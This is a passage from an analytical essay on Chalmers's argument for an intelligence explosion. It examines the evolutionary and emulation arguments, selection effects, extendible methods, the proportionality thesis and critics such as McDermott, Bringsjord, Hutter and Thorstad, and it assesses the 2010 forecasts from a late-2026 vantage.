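Engineers could do much better than nature, however. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of natural selection acted on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring. Larger brains also use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often works against them. An engineer could avoid all this and test candidates in an artificial world designed to reward reasoning. Shulman and Bostrom did not know how much this would reduce the computation needed. They thought it might be by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and doubted that this would be enough.

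The other version avoids these calculations. If blind evolution could find intelligence without great difficulty, then the problem is not extremely hard, and human engineers will probably solve it too, by whatever method. But this requires some confidence that engineers can match evolution on such problems, which needs separate evidence. Shulman and Bostrom noticed that someone with enough confidence in engineers would expect them to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution, and so would not need the evolutionary argument.

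### What our own existence shows

Both versions assume that human intelligence was not very hard to evolve. We cannot infer this just from the fact that it did evolve. To show why, Shulman and Bostrom describe two possible universes. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, human-level intelligence takes so much luck to evolve that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it.

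In either universe, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, because nobody exists to ask it on the others. This is an observation selection effect. We would observe that intelligence evolved on our planet either way, so it seems we can't use this observation to work out which universe we are in.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is right, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and then discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

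Under the **self-sampling assumption**, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all humans. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin lands heads, but only 1% of people are if it lands tails. Finding yourself in one of those rooms therefore favours heads by 100 to 1.

The **self-indication assumption** adds that, other things equal, your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so it starts out a hundred times as likely, but the discovery about your room exactly cancels this advantage.

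| Assumption | Probability of heads before you learn your room | Probability of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| Self-sampling with self-indication | 1/101 | 1/2 |

With self-sampling alone and a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, the selection effect applies fully. In both universes, every member of the class finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, so this observation favours neither universe.

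Self-indication reverses the result. The universe in which intelligence evolves easily contains about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so it becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Even if all other evidence favoured the hard universe by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the easy universe.

Self-indication may favour an intermediate difficulty for the evolution of intelligence. Only observers in our situation count, and we live on a planet where intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear, in a galaxy with no sign of anyone else. If intelligence evolved extremely easily, it would usually have appeared sooner, and others might have colonized the Earth first. The favoured difficulty is still far below the level at which intelligence would arise on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

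A conclusion this strong from so little evidence is suspicious. Self-indication has other consequences that many people would reject. Anyone who gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it is real. Self-indication can also turn a small suspicion that we live in a simulation into extreme confidence. The evolutionary argument is very strong for anyone who accepts all this, but everyone else has to look at how evolution actually happened.

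### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

The selection effect guarantees only that whatever was necessary for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors. It gives no reason to expect the same thing to happen elsewhere in the tree of life. Convergent evolution, in which an ability evolves several times independently, is therefore evidence that the ability is not very hard to evolve.

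Shulman and Bostrom found several such cases. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. The crow lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago, yet a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable in intelligence to nonhuman great apes.

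These cases count against the idea that getting from the first nervous systems to clever animals took extraordinary luck, but they leave other possibilities open. Octopus brains may work in a way that no amount of further evolution could extend to human-level thought, just as a chess program can beat people at chess without being a step towards general intelligence. All these animals also inherited features from the same ancestor. Nervous systems evolved only once, and that step may have been the lucky one. No other species has reached the human level, so the step from clever animals to humans could be the hard one, but this evidence is weakened by the fact that humans wiped out their closest rivals and may have prevented any later ones from evolving.

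The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about four billion years to evolve, which is close to the whole period for which the Earth can support life, about 5.5 billion years on current estimates. There is no obvious reason why the two should match. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect it to have appeared long ago. If it usually takes far longer than planets stay habitable, it will evolve in time on only a few of them, and their inhabitants will see roughly what we see. Carter concluded that intelligence is probably very rare, which weakens the evolutionary argument.

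But the same reasoning limits how many improbable steps there could have been. Suppose evolution had to get through *n* "hard steps" in order, each with an expected time longer than the Earth's habitable period. The chance of finishing all of them by time *t* is then roughly proportional to *tⁿ*. Among planets that finish within a habitable period *T*, the share that finish by *t* is

(t / T)ⁿ

Hanson considered a case with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left on Earth. About 80% of the available time has then passed, and 0.8⁷ is about 0.21, so only 21% of planets with intelligent life would have produced it as early as ours did. With a hundred hard steps, the share would be about two in ten billion. The model also makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

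This helps answer the worry that the human brain is the product of hundreds of lucky accidents. It limits the number of hard steps but gives little information about how hard each one was. Hanson compares the steps to locks that someone has to pick within an hour. If we hear only about people who succeeded, a lock that normally takes a million years will seem to have taken no longer than one that normally takes ten hours. So the evidence is consistent with one nearly impossible step, perhaps the first nervous system. Engineers might then get past it with little effort by copying what evolution found, since they already have fairly good models of single neurons.

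Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect does not severely weaken the evolutionary argument. The self-indication assumption strongly supports the argument, while the self-sampling assumption gives mixed results and perhaps moderate support.

Chalmers had little to add. He was fairly sympathetic to self-indication and agreed that the octopus was good evidence, but he decided that the worries about complexity and selection effects raised enough doubt to make the evolutionary argument secondary to the emulation argument. He remarked that one sound argument for the premise is enough. His choice seems right, because the emulation argument starts from brains that already exist and so does not depend on how lucky evolution was to produce them.

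### How the forecasts fared

In 2010 Chalmers named brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as candidate methods for reaching human-level AI. He did not intend his arguments from emulation and evolution to identify which method would succeed. He doubted only direct programming, in which people write the whole program. He described machine learning in a single phrase, as an initial system with a learning algorithm that leads to AI when exposed to the right environment. He also urged caution because every method had gone through a cycle of optimism and disappointment.

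Machine learning was the route to AI that worked. Nobody has emulated a human brain or evolved a human-level mind from scratch. The leading systems of late 2026 are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text and then trained further. They prove conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still fail at a good deal of work that human professionals do reliably.

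Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. Whether it has already arrived depends on how one reads his definition, "at least as intelligent as an average human". Shulman and Bostrom foresaw this difficulty in a footnote, where they said that uniformly human-level performance was unlikely, except perhaps through close emulation of brains, because software was already superhuman in many fields. AI has developed in this uneven way. The best systems are now well above the average person on most purely intellectual tasks, so on a natural reading of his definition, human-level AI has arrived sooner than Chalmers expected. Someone who also requires every practical and physical skill of an average adult can say that it is still some way off, but fourteen of his thirty years remain. His forecast looks too cautious. He also put the probability of human-level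 AI by 2100 at somewhere over one half, which looks safe and is probably too low.

Chalmers was partly right that software was the main bottleneck, because faster chips without better algorithms would not have turned the systems of 2010 into today's. But neural networks were already decades old, and they became powerful only when people trained them with far more data and computing power. Hardware trends were a better guide than he allowed. Kurzweil's date of 2030 for human-level AI now looks closer to right than the dates Chalmers had in mind, although Kurzweil based it on brain emulation, which has not arrived.

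The success of machine learning supports the equivalence premise more directly than either of Chalmers's arguments did. As in the evolutionary argument, an automatic process of trial and adjustment finds a system that no designer fully understands. But this success does not show that intelligence was easy to evolve, since the networks learned from the writings of people who were already intelligent, and evolution had no such help. Shulman and Bostrom's remark about confident engineers now applies, because people can judge what engineers can do from this evidence and no longer need to infer it from evolution.

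In *papers on AI and computation*, Chalmers has since written that he thinks the argument for an intelligence explosion "holds up pretty well", but he does not give a new date.

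## Why would human-level AI lead to something far more intelligent?

The equivalence premise takes the argument only as far as human-level AI. Chalmers bases the extension premise, which goes from there to AI+, on how technology usually improves. He uses Good's idea of machines that design better machines only to support the amplification premise, which goes from AI+ to superintelligence.

### Extendible methods

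Chalmers begins with an ordinary observation about computing. Whatever product people make, a better one soon makes it obsolete, and he expects AI to be no exception. The argument runs:

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon have the capacity to extend that method.
3. Extending a method that produces AI will yield AI+.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI+ will come soon after AI.

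An extendible method is one that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent systems. Chalmers says that everything after the opening premise follows immediately from this definition. But the claim that extending the method will yield AI+ doesn't quite follow, because AI only has to match the average human, while AI+ has to exceed the most intelligent one. A method that people could easily improve until it matched a good engineer, but no further, would be extendible and never produce AI+. This hole in the argument is probably small. Average people and geniuses have brains of the same basic design, so a method that can match an average person probably doesn't need enormous improvement to surpass a genius.

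Some methods of making intelligence may not be extendible, meaning that improving the method may not produce greater intelligence. People already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but Chalmers points out that having better sex would not make the babies geniuses. Genetic engineering might make reproduction extendible one day. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because once a copy of a brain is good enough, making it more accurate only makes it more like the original person, not more intelligent.

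Chalmers rests the equivalence premise mainly on emulation, which is awkward because emulation may not go beyond the human level. He deals with this by allowing an indirect route, in which a method that is not extendible soon leads to one that is. Emulated researchers on fast hardware, or in large clusters, might create AI+ much sooner than ordinary people could. Engineers might also modify the emulations to make them more intelligent, or study them to learn how thinking works. But he accepts that emulation alone will not be enough.

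Chalmers thinks the other candidates are probably extendible. Programmers can improve almost any program in several respects. With machine learning or artificial evolution, they can improve the algorithm or let the process run further. He also thinks that if AI is possible, some learning or evolutionary process should be able to produce it. This part of his case has held up well, since developers have repeatedly obtained more capable systems by improving machine learning algorithms and by running the learning process further.

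### McDermott and the limits of a method

The AI researcher Drew McDermott was much less confident. His commentary, *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012), was printed in a faulty draft because of a miscommunication with the editors, and he put a corrected version on his website. According to Awret, he argued against the extendibility of programming, machine learning and artificial evolution. He also thought nobody could count on better hardware, because breakthroughs come in unpredictable jumps. This unpredictability is more a reason to doubt that AI+ will follow "soon after" than to doubt that it will follow at all.

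In a further report, McDermott (2012) stated in *Theorem (informal statement)* that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can *check* a proposed solution that quickly. For example, it is easy to check that a school timetable has no clashes, but it can be very hard to find a timetable without any. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. If they are right, McDermott's theorem would imply that no extendible methods exist.

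The theorem depends on McDermott's very demanding definition, which requires each improved program to solve, in polynomial time, every solvable problem of a certain size in one of the hardest classes in NP, with that size growing from step to step. People can't do this either. An intelligence explosion requires only that machines vastly outperform people, which they could do without meeting this definition. McDermott agreed with this rebuttal.

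He also made a simpler objection, that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that his argument doesn't require unlimited extendibility. He uses extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, where "small finite extendibility is enough", and after that he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods. This answers the objection, as long as "small" covers the whole range from an average person to someone more intelligent than Einstein.

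### Could humans be at a limit?

Another objection to the extension premise is that nothing can be more intelligent than we are. A weaker objection is that more intelligent systems are possible, but there is no easy path to them from systems like us, or that people can create intelligence only up to their own level. Chalmers did not find any of these especially plausible, but he said the possibility should at least be noted.

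Chalmers argued that physics and the principles of computation may well limit intelligence, but that there is little reason to think humans are close to the limit. He thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach it recently. In his reply, he borrowed a similar remark from McDermott, that it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilization were also the highest level possible. This second reason seems better. Humans built civilizations very soon, by evolutionary standards, after they became able to, so we are probably not far above the minimum.

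Chalmers later made the point in a conversation with Dennett, Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, where he said that the hundred billion or so humans who have lived are "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. The size of that space doesn't tell us much by itself, because the rest of it could consist of minds less intelligent than ours. Human weaknesses are more relevant. People forget most of what they read and can keep only a few things in mind at once, so a machine with human abilities and a much better memory would already be more intelligent than we are.

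The worry about paths comes from "hill-climbing", a way of searching for good designs by making one small improvement after another. A hill-climber stops when every small change makes things worse, even if a much higher hill is nearby. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely to trap AI designers just above the human level, because a design can vary in an enormous number of ways and all of them would have to lead downhill. Designers can also use what he calls "hill-leaping", spotting a promising kind of design some distance away and going straight to it. Evolution can't do that, because every intermediate animal has to survive and reproduce. Chalmers allows that some designs might be out of reach of both methods, but he thinks the two together can take us far beyond ordinary human capacities.

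Chalmers says less about the idea that people cannot create anything more intelligent than themselves. He replies that we seem able to emulate brains and then improve on them, which largely repeats the case for the extension premise. Chess programs are more direct evidence. By 2010, they had long been beating the people who wrote them, so people can build programs that surpass their own ability, at least in narrow tasks.

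If designing a superior mind from scratch proved too hard, people might still improve the minds they have. Chalmers mentions doing this through genes, drugs, surgery, education and brain implants. He also mentions surrounding the brain with such good tools that they become part of an "extended mind", an idea he and the philosopher Andy Clark proposed in 1998. He counts a sufficiently intelligent system of this kind as AI+ if some of its cognitive parts are not biological. But biological tissue limits a mind's speed and probably its abilities, so he suspects enhanced brains would be at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion.

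### The induction

Chalmers argues for the amplification premise by turning Good's reasoning into a proof by mathematical induction. Such a proof shows that a claim holds for the first case, here the first generation of machines, and that if it holds for one case, it also holds for the next. It follows that the claim holds for every case.

Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and AI₀ the human or machine that created it. Let δ (delta) be the difference in intelligence between them. One system is "significantly more intelligent" than another if it is ahead by at least δ. Each later machine, AIₙ₊₁, is an AI that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. The argument is then:

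1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every *n* greater than 0, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every *n*, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, if there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++.

The first premise is true by definition. Most of the support for premise 2 is also definitional, since AIₙ is by definition more intelligent than its creator, and without defeaters it will use whatever capacity it has to create intelligent systems. The rest depends on the substantive claim that if AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁, it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any AIₙ₋₁ can create.

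For example, suppose the human designers score 100 and build an AI₁ that scores 110, so δ is 10. The best machine the designers can build therefore scores at least 110. AI₁ is 10 points ahead of the designers, so by the substantive claim it can build a machine at least 10 points better than their best, which means at least 120. That machine can build one that scores at least 130, and so on.

The claim is much stronger than the statement that a better designer will design better machines. Good's paragraph supports that weaker statement, which would be true even if AI₁ could only design a successor with an intelligence of 110.1. Chalmers calls the stronger assumption a proportionality thesis and regards it as the most crucial one in the argument. Critics such as Thorstad think the thesis lacks support.

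The scores also leave it unclear who AI₀ is. Large teams build AI, and a machine somewhat more intelligent than any member of the team may still be worse at designing machines than the whole team. A proponent can answer that people could run many copies of AI₁, which might then work as a team. How that team compared with the human one would depend on how many copies people could afford to run.

The argument so far doesn't establish how long each step would take, so Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our brains. Each later step should then take much less time than the step from humans to AI+.

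The chain could also begin below the human level. A less intelligent system might be able to improve itself until it reached AI, then AI+, then AI++. Chalmers's example is AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that rewrites its own code when it can prove the change would be an improvement. Schmidhuber told the symposium that people should stop discussing the singularity so abstractly, because AI research had nearly reached it. Chalmers replied that researchers' bold claims about their own systems call for some caution, and that working Gödel machines lagged far behind the theory. His caution was justified, because the most capable AI systems have come from a different approach.

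### Do shrinking steps refute it?

McDermott thought the induction was unsound. He argued that if each increase in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the one before, the series will approach a limit. In the example with scores, gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20 points, so no machine would ever score more than 120.

Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definitions. Each AIₙ₊₁ is by definition at least δ more intelligent than AIₙ, so a series whose gains shrink below δ is not the kind the argument describes. This is correct, but it only shows that the argument is valid. If gains do shrink this way, the machine that scores 115 is just 5 points better than AI₁, so it is not an AI₂. Premise 2 is then false, and the argument still fails. Chalmers accepted that one could question the premise, and the definitions don't settle whether gains would shrink.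 That depends on facts about intelligence and design.

Chalmers's argument needs only enough steps to reach superintelligence, perhaps fewer than a hundred. He had already made this point in the target article to answer another objection to premise 2, that it covers every *n* although no physical process can go on improving forever. The proportionality thesis need not hold for every possible system either, as long as people can build an AI+ of some particular type and each system of that type can build a significantly better one of the same type.

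### Differences, ratios and the choice of scale

So far δ has been a difference, a fixed number of points. Chalmers notices that somebody might doubt whether any number of such steps would add up to superintelligence. He therefore suggests treating δ as a ratio, and defining AI++ as some fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times. The choice makes an enormous difference to the number of generations:

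| Generation | Score if each step adds 10 points | Score if each step adds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (human designers) | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 |
| 49 | 590 | 10,672 |
| 990 | 10,000 | astronomically large |

With a ratio of 1.1, the number of generations needed for a hundredfold rise is

log 100 / log 1.1 ≈ 48.3

so the 49th generation is the first to pass the mark. With a fixed gain of 10 points it takes 990 generations. If "soon after" means within thirty years, each generation can take about seven months in the first case, but only eleven days in the second.

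A hundredfold rise in intelligence takes 95 generations if each generation gains 5% on the last, and 463 if each gains 1%.

All this assumes that "10% more intelligent" means something definite. Chalmers admits a problem here. For almost any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is a rescaled measure on which it fails. Suppose that three researchers, A, B and C, rate the same series of machines. All of them give humans a score of 1, and all rank the machines in the same order, but B uses a logarithmic version of A's scale and C uses a scale that cannot go above 2:

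| Generation | Researcher A | Researcher B | Researcher C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 1.875 |
| 7 | 128 | 8 | 1.992 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 1.999 |

A, B and C agree about what each machine can do, but A reports an explosion, B reports steady progress, and C reports the kind of shrinking gains that McDermott described.

With real measurements too, whether progress looks fast or slow depends on the measure chosen. According to *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's article, exponential growth in computing power has historically brought only linear gains on almost any performance measure plausibly related to intelligence, including chess and Go. But the usual chess rating is a logarithmic scale, on which an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore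 an exponential rise in the odds.

Chalmers responds by restricting the argument to measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence. If a system scores far above humans on such a measure, we would intuitively call it far more intelligent than a human. This rules out measures that count a trivial improvement as a hundredfold one, but intuition is a poor guide to how much more intelligent one superhuman machine is than another. IQ scores do not help either, because they show how a person ranks among other people. A score of 200 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 100.

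In "The Mystery of David Chalmers", a commentary mostly about consciousness, Dennett complained in passing that any measure of intelligence we devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers defended human-centred measures and suggested that the argument might still go through on some measure that humans did not devise. That is true, but nobody could check it without having the measure. He could have given a stronger answer from the target article, where he shows how to state the argument without any measure of intelligence.

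### An explosion without "intelligence"

Some researchers think that a single general ability, usually called *g*, underlies people's performance on many different mental tasks. Others regard it as a statistical artefact. Even if *g* is real, abilities that correlate in humans might not correlate in machines. Chalmers therefore replaces intelligence with two more specific capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that as it increases, the ability to create systems that have it increases at least proportionately. H is a capacity we care about that depends on G. For example, G might be programming ability, and H some kind of reasoning.

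He makes this precise with the idea of a parameter, a function that gives every cognitive system a positive number. For each parameter G there is a second parameter, G′, which measures how good a system is at creating systems with G. If the best programmer that a machine can build scores 50 for programming, the machine's G′ is 50, whatever its own score. Chalmers then defines two ways in which one parameter can follow another within a class of systems:

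- G **strictly tracks** H if, whenever system *a* has more G than system *b*, H(*a*)/H(*b*) is at least as large as G(*a*)/G(*b*). A system with twice the G has at least twice the H.
- G **loosely tracks** H if, for any level of H one cares to name, there is a level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H. (There must be some systems with that much G.)

Chalmers calls a cognitive capacity G self-amplifying, starting from us, if it meets two conditions. First, we can create systems with more G than we have. Second, among the systems that descend from us through a series of increases in G, any increase in G brings at least a proportional increase in G′, the capacity to create systems with G.

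The explosion then follows in a few lines. Call ourselves AI₀, and let AI₁ be a system we create with δ times our G, where δ is greater than 1. Because G strictly tracks G′, AI₁ has at least δ times our ability to create systems with G:

G′(AI₁) ≥ δ · G′(AI₀) ≥ δ · G(AI₁)

The last step holds because we were able to create AI₁ itself. So AI₁ can create an AI₂ with at least δ times its own G. Repeating this gives

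G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ · G(AI₀)

If G grows by 10% a generation, it again rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. If G loosely tracks H, a high enough G will bring any level of H. Chalmers considers a case in which H rises a hundredfold only when G rises a thousandfold, which takes 73 generations at the same rate.

The definition of loose tracking also allows H to grow much more slowly than this. Suppose H rises by one human-sized unit each time G rises tenfold. For H to rise a hundredfold, G must then reach 10⁹⁹ times the human level. If G grows 10% per generation, that takes 2,392 generations, or almost two centuries at one generation a month. H would "explode" only in the sense of having no upper limit, and the amplification premise would be false because it allows only decades. Chalmers's formal argument therefore needs a further assumption about how quickly H follows G.

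The problem of scale remains even if we leave intelligence out of the argument, because strict tracking still compares ratios. For a simple chain in which each machine's best creation is a slightly better machine, one can always choose a scale on which G doubles every time, so self-amplification alone shows very little. But H can be something with natural units, such as the number of diseases a system could cure in a year. If that number rises from one to a hundred, the change is important whatever scale anyone uses for G. This is also the best reply to Dennett, because we can look for an explosion in something we already know how to count, without needing a neutral measure of intelligence.

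### Why G might grow while H does not

Chalmers sums up this version as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". Each part can fail. He calls a failure of correlation a correlation obstacle. In that case, machines might become better and better at programming without becoming much better at science, war, peacemaking or anything else that matters to us.

One possible reason is that H has a ceiling. For example, no amount of programming ability will produce a noughts and crosses player that improves on perfect play. Other capacities may depend on something that programming does not supply. For example, a machine that designs experiments brilliantly still has to wait for cells to grow. Chalmers thought that a correlation was more plausible for science than for happiness, and that measures of intelligence might correlate better with calculation than with wisdom.

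The uneven abilities of recent AI give some support to the worry. A person who can prove difficult theorems can usually also easily handle the ordinary professional tasks at which current systems still fail. The correlations between abilities that make "intelligence" a useful word for humans are evidently weaker in these systems, though improvements in one ability have often come with improvements in others.

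Chalmers replies that the correlation needs to hold only within some type of system that we can build. He adds that it is enough for G to correlate with H′, the capacity to *create* systems with H, even if it doesn't correlate with H itself. For example, a superb designer may be no happier than anyone else but still be able to design happy systems. Happiness could then explode along with design capacity, either in the main line of machines or in offshoots that the designers create.

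Appealing to H′ widens the range of capacities that might explode, but it also makes the result less certain. An ability that grows along with a machine's other abilities arrives without anyone choosing it, but a machine that can create happy or peaceful systems will do so only if it wants to. The appeal also doesn't help with capacities that have a ceiling, since no designer can build a player that is better than perfect. Chalmers called the extent of the correlations "a substantive open question" and suspected that there would be enough of them to make any explosion an interesting one. He gave no detailed argument for this, and the question probably has to be settled one capacity at a time.

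### Bringsjord's barrier

Bringsjord argued that no series of improvements would be enough, because superintelligence lies beyond a mathematical limit on what ordinary computers can do. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory, and ordinary computers can compute only what a Turing machine can. Mathematicians have described "super-Turing" machines that could compute more. One might be able to tell, for every program, whether it would ever stop running, which Alan Turing proved that no Turing machine can do. According to Chalmers, Bringsjord's main argument was that Turing-level machines can never create super-Turing ones, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI++.

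Chalmers answered that intelligence does not depend on computational class. If human brains are at the Turing level, then so are those of mice and apes, yet there is an enormous range of intelligence between a mouse and Einstein. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein is near the top of what that class allows. Chalmers's reply succeeds, because a 1980s home computer with enough memory and time could compute everything a modern data centre can. Two machines in the same class can therefore differ hugely in what they achieve in practice.

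Chalmers also doubted that the barrier exists for a machine that can act on the world. The mathematics shows only that a Turing-level machine can't do super-Turing work with its own resources and digital input. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine could imitate, an ordinary computer could still print instructions for assembling a device that uses them, because the instructions are a finite string of symbols. Finding the right instructions might be extremely difficult, but the mathematics doesn't rule it out.

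Bringsjord's secondary argument was that humans are already super-Turing and AI is not, which would rule out even human-level AI. Chalmers answered this as he had answered Penrose.

### Speed and intelligence

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter agreed with Chalmers about the prospects for a singularity, but he questioned whether one can separate an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. According to Awret's summary of his commentary, *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter argues for a speed explosion and says the idea of an intelligence explosion needs a better definition of universal intelligence, one that applies to any system.

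Chalmers agreed that the boundary is hard to draw, but suggested that we can still distinguish faster hardware from better algorithms reasonably well, and then stipulate which counts as an increase in intelligence. He had already stipulated in the target article that speed alone does not count.

That stipulation is hard to combine with his other one, that intelligence is purely a matter of behaviour. Given unlimited time and paper, a person could carry out any computer program by hand, including a superintelligent one, and eventually write down the same answers. Judged only by their answers, the person and the machine are equally intelligent. A behavioural measure therefore has to take some account of time, and faster systems will then score higher. Counting each system's own steps of thought instead of hours would require knowing what counts as a single step in a brain and in a chip. Chalmers's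 reply therefore doesn't refute Hutter's point, although the point is more of a problem for the definition of a singularity than for the expectation that one will happen.

Hutter also asked whether anybody would notice an explosion. If everything in a virtual world sped up equally, its inhabitants would see no change inside it, and the outside world would seem to slow drastically. Chalmers thought they would probably find something to compare themselves with that had not sped up. He added that better algorithms would probably make a difference in kind that was visible even during a speed explosion.

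Chalmers also had a fallback reply to McDermott, based on speed. Even if human thinking is already close to the best possible, he argued, faster machines and more of them might together produce something very near to AI++. He imagined a being that could do in one second what took the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project five years. He thought the gap between that being and us would be at least as large as the gap between us and a dog, even if it were smaller than the gap between us and a mouse.

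Five years is about 160 million seconds, so to do five years of thinking in one second, hundreds of copies of a genius would each have to think 160 million times as fast as a person. Chalmers does not estimate whether that is feasible. The Manhattan Project also had to build enormous factories to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would not have sped up the machinery by the same factor. A much smaller gain in speed could still transform work that people do mainly by thinking, such as mathematics or programming, but by Chalmers's stipulation this would not be an intelligence explosion.

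## Does more intelligence bring proportionately more ability to design intelligence?

Chalmers's induction depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on this thesis and on the structure of "intelligence space", the range of possible minds. He found it a "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators focused on either. McDermott came closest, with his remark about a series of shrinking gains.

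According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), in 2016 the AI researcher Toby Walsh included diminishing returns among his objections to the singularity. Thorstad's 2024 article is a much fuller attack, and economists have since tried to measure whether AI research behaves as the thesis requires.

### Gains that shrink

Chalmers described one way the thesis could fail. Perhaps a 10% increase in intelligence lets a machine design a successor that is only 5% better than itself, the successor can manage only 2.5%, and so on. Multiplying the gains together gives

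1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

If the human designers score 100, no machine in the series will ever score 122, however many generations follow.

Halving is a steep rate of decline, however. Suppose that the first gain is again 10%, but each later gain is some other fixed share of the one before:

| Each gain as a share of the previous one | Highest level the series approaches (designers = 1) | First generation to pass 100 |
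|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.21 | never |
| 90% | 2.7 | never |
| 95% | 7 | never |
| 98% | about 130 | 144th |
| 99% | about 17,000 | 65th |
| 100% | no limit | 49th |

Chalmers's argument doesn't need exact proportionality. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase, the series will still reach it when the gains shrink by 1% or 2% a generation, but if they shrink by 5%, it levels off at seven times the human level. Nobody in 2010 had evidence precise enough to tell these cases apart.

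Having no ceiling is not enough either. If each generation's gain is 10% divided by its number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence will eventually pass any level, but a hundredfold increase will take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations.

### Turing and the superteacher

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, his term for a reason why no interesting capacity might amplify itself. He still found proportionality plausible on an intuitive measure of intelligence. If anything, he expected a 10% increase to bring so many intellectual breakthroughs that the next increase would be much larger than 10%. He argued that small differences between human designers seem to produce large differences in what they design, giving the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

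Chalmers also relied on hill-leaping, the idea that designers can leap past dead ends. Even if they can, the next leap may gain less than the last, because they may take the best leaps first.

At a discussion at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience pointed out that the argument about designing machines might also apply to teaching people. Chalmers turned this into a parody of Good's paragraph. It defines a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teachers also teach teachers, a superteacher could train even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be a "teaching explosion".

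Chalmers thought it far from clear that we could train a superteacher, since no simple extension of ordinary teacher training seems likely to produce one. He also doubted that proportionality holds for teaching. A teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain will probably shrink the gains at some point. He allowed that a defender of the original argument could say AI design differs in these respects, and he left readers to consider the comparison.

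The parody shows that Good's form of argument proves nothing by itself, because people have been teaching teachers for thousands of years without an explosion. A teacher, however, has to work with the brain a pupil already has, while an AI designer can change the machine's size, speed and architecture. This difference answers the worry about a fixed brain, but it does not establish proportionality for AI, because the designer may still find each improvement harder than the last.

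### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad attacks the thesis by questioning the growth it implies. He doubts that machine intelligence will grow fast enough, for long enough, to exceed the human level by orders of magnitude.

He begins by arguing that such an extraordinary claim carries a burden of proof that a fast start alone cannot meet. For example, the world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 extended the trend to predict an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

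His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back: the easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. He gives three examples:

- **Drugs.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
- **Crops.** Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in yields per acre fell by 15%.
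- **Computer chips.** Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept this up from 1971 to 2014 although the productivity of its research fell eighteen-fold, because it put in enormously more labour and capital.

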